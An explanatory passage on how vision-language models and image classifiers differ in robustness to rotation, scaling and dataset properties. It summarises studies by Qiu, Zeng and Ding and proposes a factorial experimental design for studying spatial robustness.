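Rankings of vision-language models also change with the type of image. Qiu and colleagues tested these models on 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, 52 handwritten and 52 printed English letters, and 800 pictures in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). When asked whether rotating one image could produce another, GPT-5.2 was 5 to 8 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro on every style of picture, but 15 points less accurate on printed letters.

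A small change in the instructions could reverse the ranking even on the same dataset. For three scripts, Qiu and colleagues added two worked examples to the question, one of a matching pair and one of a non-matching pair. The table shows accuracy averaged over both kinds of pair.

| Script | GPT-5.2, no examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no examples | GPT-5.2, two examples | Gemini 2.5 Pro, two examples |
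|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malayalam | 64% | 69% | 88% | 66% |
| Tengwar | 60% | 64% | 74% | 62% |
| Braille | 54% | 75% | 83% | 62% |

Gemini led on all three scripts without examples, while GPT-5.2 led on all three with examples. Each script has only a few dozen characters, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. But GPT-5.2 gained 14 to 29 points with examples, which suggests that many of its errors without them came from misinterpreting the question rather than failing to recognise rotated characters.

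Qiu and colleagues also shrank characters to between 10% and 90% of their original size and asked whether each was still the same character. The material that was hardest under scaling was not the hardest under rotation.

| Material | Rotation: GPT-5.2 | Rotation: Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaling: GPT-5.2 | Scaling: Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed English letters | 74% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
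| Handwritten English letters | 68% | 68% | 98% | 97% |
| Characters from 50 scripts | 76% | 77% | 80% | 83% |

Qiu and colleagues argue that the models rely on familiarity. This explanation fits the scaling results better than the rotation results, because in the rotation test both models did better on the 50 scripts, many of them rare, than on English handwriting. The instructions also differed between the tests. The models were told to ignore differences in size in the scaling test, but in the rotation test they were asked whether a rotation would turn one image into the other.

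Some errors on transformed images are not caused by the transformation. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, recognised only 62% of matching character pairs from the 50 scripts when one character was smaller, and only 63% when the two images were identical, so scaling can explain very little of its failure. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised all the identical pairs but only 75% of the scaled ones, so scaling did affect that model.

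A model that fails to match rotated pictures may still be able to classify them. Qwen3-VL-8B scored about 50% on the rotation question for every style of picture, no better than guessing. But when Qiu and colleagues showed it the same kinds of pairs and asked it to choose the object's name from seven options, it was right at least 96% of the time. This doesn't prove that it can classify rotated objects, because one picture in each pair was upright and the model could have identified the object from that picture alone.

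### How many properties differ between datasets?

Whole datasets differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference affects a classifier's vulnerability. The usual benchmarks differ in image size, colour and number of classes, but even large photograph collections with similar aims are easy to tell apart. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a network on a million images from each of three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, to identify which collection an image came from. It was right for 82% of new images, compared with 33% by guessing.

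To find out what distinguishes the collections, they trained new networks on versions of the images that kept only some of the information.

| What the network saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth at each pixel | 73.1% |
| Coarse detail only | 70.4% |
| Boxes around objects, with their names | 61.9% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |

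The outlines and depth maps are the best evidence that the collections differ in layout, because they contain no colour, texture or object names. However, one can often recognise an object from its outline, so they don't measure layout alone. The boxes show roughly where objects are and how large, but the names also reveal what the objects are.

The images also contain clues besides layout, since accuracy was still close to 82% when Zeng and colleagues cut them into squares 16 pixels wide and shuffled the squares. The different kinds of information overlap, so one can't add up the percentages or use them to rank the differences by importance. The study also didn't measure spatial robustness, so it doesn't show which of these differences would affect robustness.

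Several of the differences tend to occur together. DataComp images contain the fewest kinds of object and often have plain backgrounds, while YFCC images contain more kinds and are often outdoor scenes. Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp's images focus on single objects partly because its creators selected images that resemble ImageNet's. If a network trained on DataComp were less robust to shifts than one trained on YFCC, possible causes would include the plain backgrounds, the lack of other objects and several other properties.

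### Changing a dataset without changing its meaning

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, show how to avoid this problem. They made several versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the same pictures and labels but different pixel values, and trained new networks on each version. They tested attacks on individual pixel values, not shifts or rotations. Since the two kinds of robustness are largely independent, the results are only an analogy for spatial robustness, but the same design would work for studying spatial robustness directly.

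MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, so Ding and colleagues smoothed their edges to add more greys. CIFAR-10 photographs have many intermediate values, so they pushed these towards the extremes. A pixel value x between 0 and 1 becomes

½ + ½ · sign(2x − 1) · |2x − 1|^(2/p)

where p is the level of saturation. Level 2 changes nothing. A pixel with the value 0.6 becomes 0.72 at level 4 and 0.91 at level 16.

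The table shows ordinary accuracy for networks with standard training, and accuracy under attack for networks trained to resist pixel changes. The attacks on MNIST allowed much larger changes than those on CIFAR-10, so results are comparable only between versions of the same dataset.

| Dataset version | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under pixel attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pure black and white | 98.5% | 98.1% |
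| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, most smoothed | 99.0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 43.2% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 4 | 93.8% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, saturation level 16 | 92.9% | 79.4% |

Saturating the CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy under attack by 36 points but changed ordinary accuracy by only 2. The pictures, labels, network and attack were the same, so the change in pixel values must have caused the difference. Comparing the original MNIST with the original CIFAR-10 would support a much weaker conclusion.

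Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for why saturation affects accuracy under attack, and neither was sufficient. The first was that an attacker has less room to change a pixel that is already black or white. But letting the attack go beyond the normal range of pixel values made almost no difference to saturated CIFAR-10 images. The second was that saturation moves the classes further apart. But when they reduced the contrast of some MNIST versions to make the distances between classes equal, accuracy under attack still ranged from 91% to 99%.

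### An experiment that could identify a cause

A similar experiment for spatial robustness would start from one set of photographs and make versions that differ in a single property, such as object position, background or resolution. Researchers would train the same network from scratch on each version and test it on all of them, to separate the effect of the training images from the difficulty of the test images.

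Several other things have to stay the same:

- Border fill: the simplest choice is a moving cropping window for every version.
- Relative shift: a shift of 3 pixels in a 32-pixel image matches one of 21 pixels in a 224-pixel image. Both are 9.4% of the width, and neither blends pixels.
- Augmentation: random crops would move the objects around in the version that is meant to have centred objects, so the researchers should leave them out or test them as a separate property.
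- Training data: each version should have the same classes and the same number of images.

The effect of one property can depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction, so changing one property at a time is still not enough. The following example uses invented numbers. They give retained accuracy under the worst shift for networks trained on four versions of the same photographs.

| Objects in the training images | 32 pixels wide | 224 pixels wide |
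|---|---|---|
| All in the centre | 40% | 45% |
| Scattered | 50% | 85% |

A team that used only centred objects would find that higher resolution adds 5 points and might conclude that resolution hardly matters, while a team that used only scattered objects would find that it adds 35 points. Both measurements would be correct, but neither would establish the general effect of resolution. The interaction between resolution and object position is the difference between the two effects, 35 − 5 = 30 points.

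Now suppose that a third team compares two existing benchmarks, one with small images of centred objects and the other with large images of scattered objects. It would find a difference of 45 points but could not divide it between the two properties. Raising the resolution alone adds 5 points and scattering the objects alone adds 10, so the remaining 30 points of improvement require both changes. To discover this, the team would have to test all four combinations in a factorial design.

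Interactions of this kind occur in real experiments. On CIFAR-10, black margins raised worst-case accuracy under shifts by 17 percentage points for the network that Engstrom and colleagues trained with random crops, but by only 2 points for the one trained without them. Ding and colleagues found an interaction between the dataset and the network's width. On the original CIFAR-10, their narrower network was more accurate under pixel attack than one four times as wide (45.5% against 43.2%), but at saturation level 16 the wider network was more accurate (79.4% against 75.5%).

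An experiment with a single network could therefore give a misleading answer about the dataset. Researchers should repeat the factorial design with several architectures, and train each more than once because results vary between runs. With two properties, five architectures and three runs of each, this takes 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 networks. With four properties it takes 240, which is practical for small images but takes a lot of computation at ImageNet's scale.

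Some properties are hard to change in the same photographs. For example, software can't supply new viewpoints. Moving an object to a new place or background means cutting it out and pasting it, which can leave artefacts. Even the version with centred objects should therefore be made by cutting and pasting, so that the artefacts are equal across versions.
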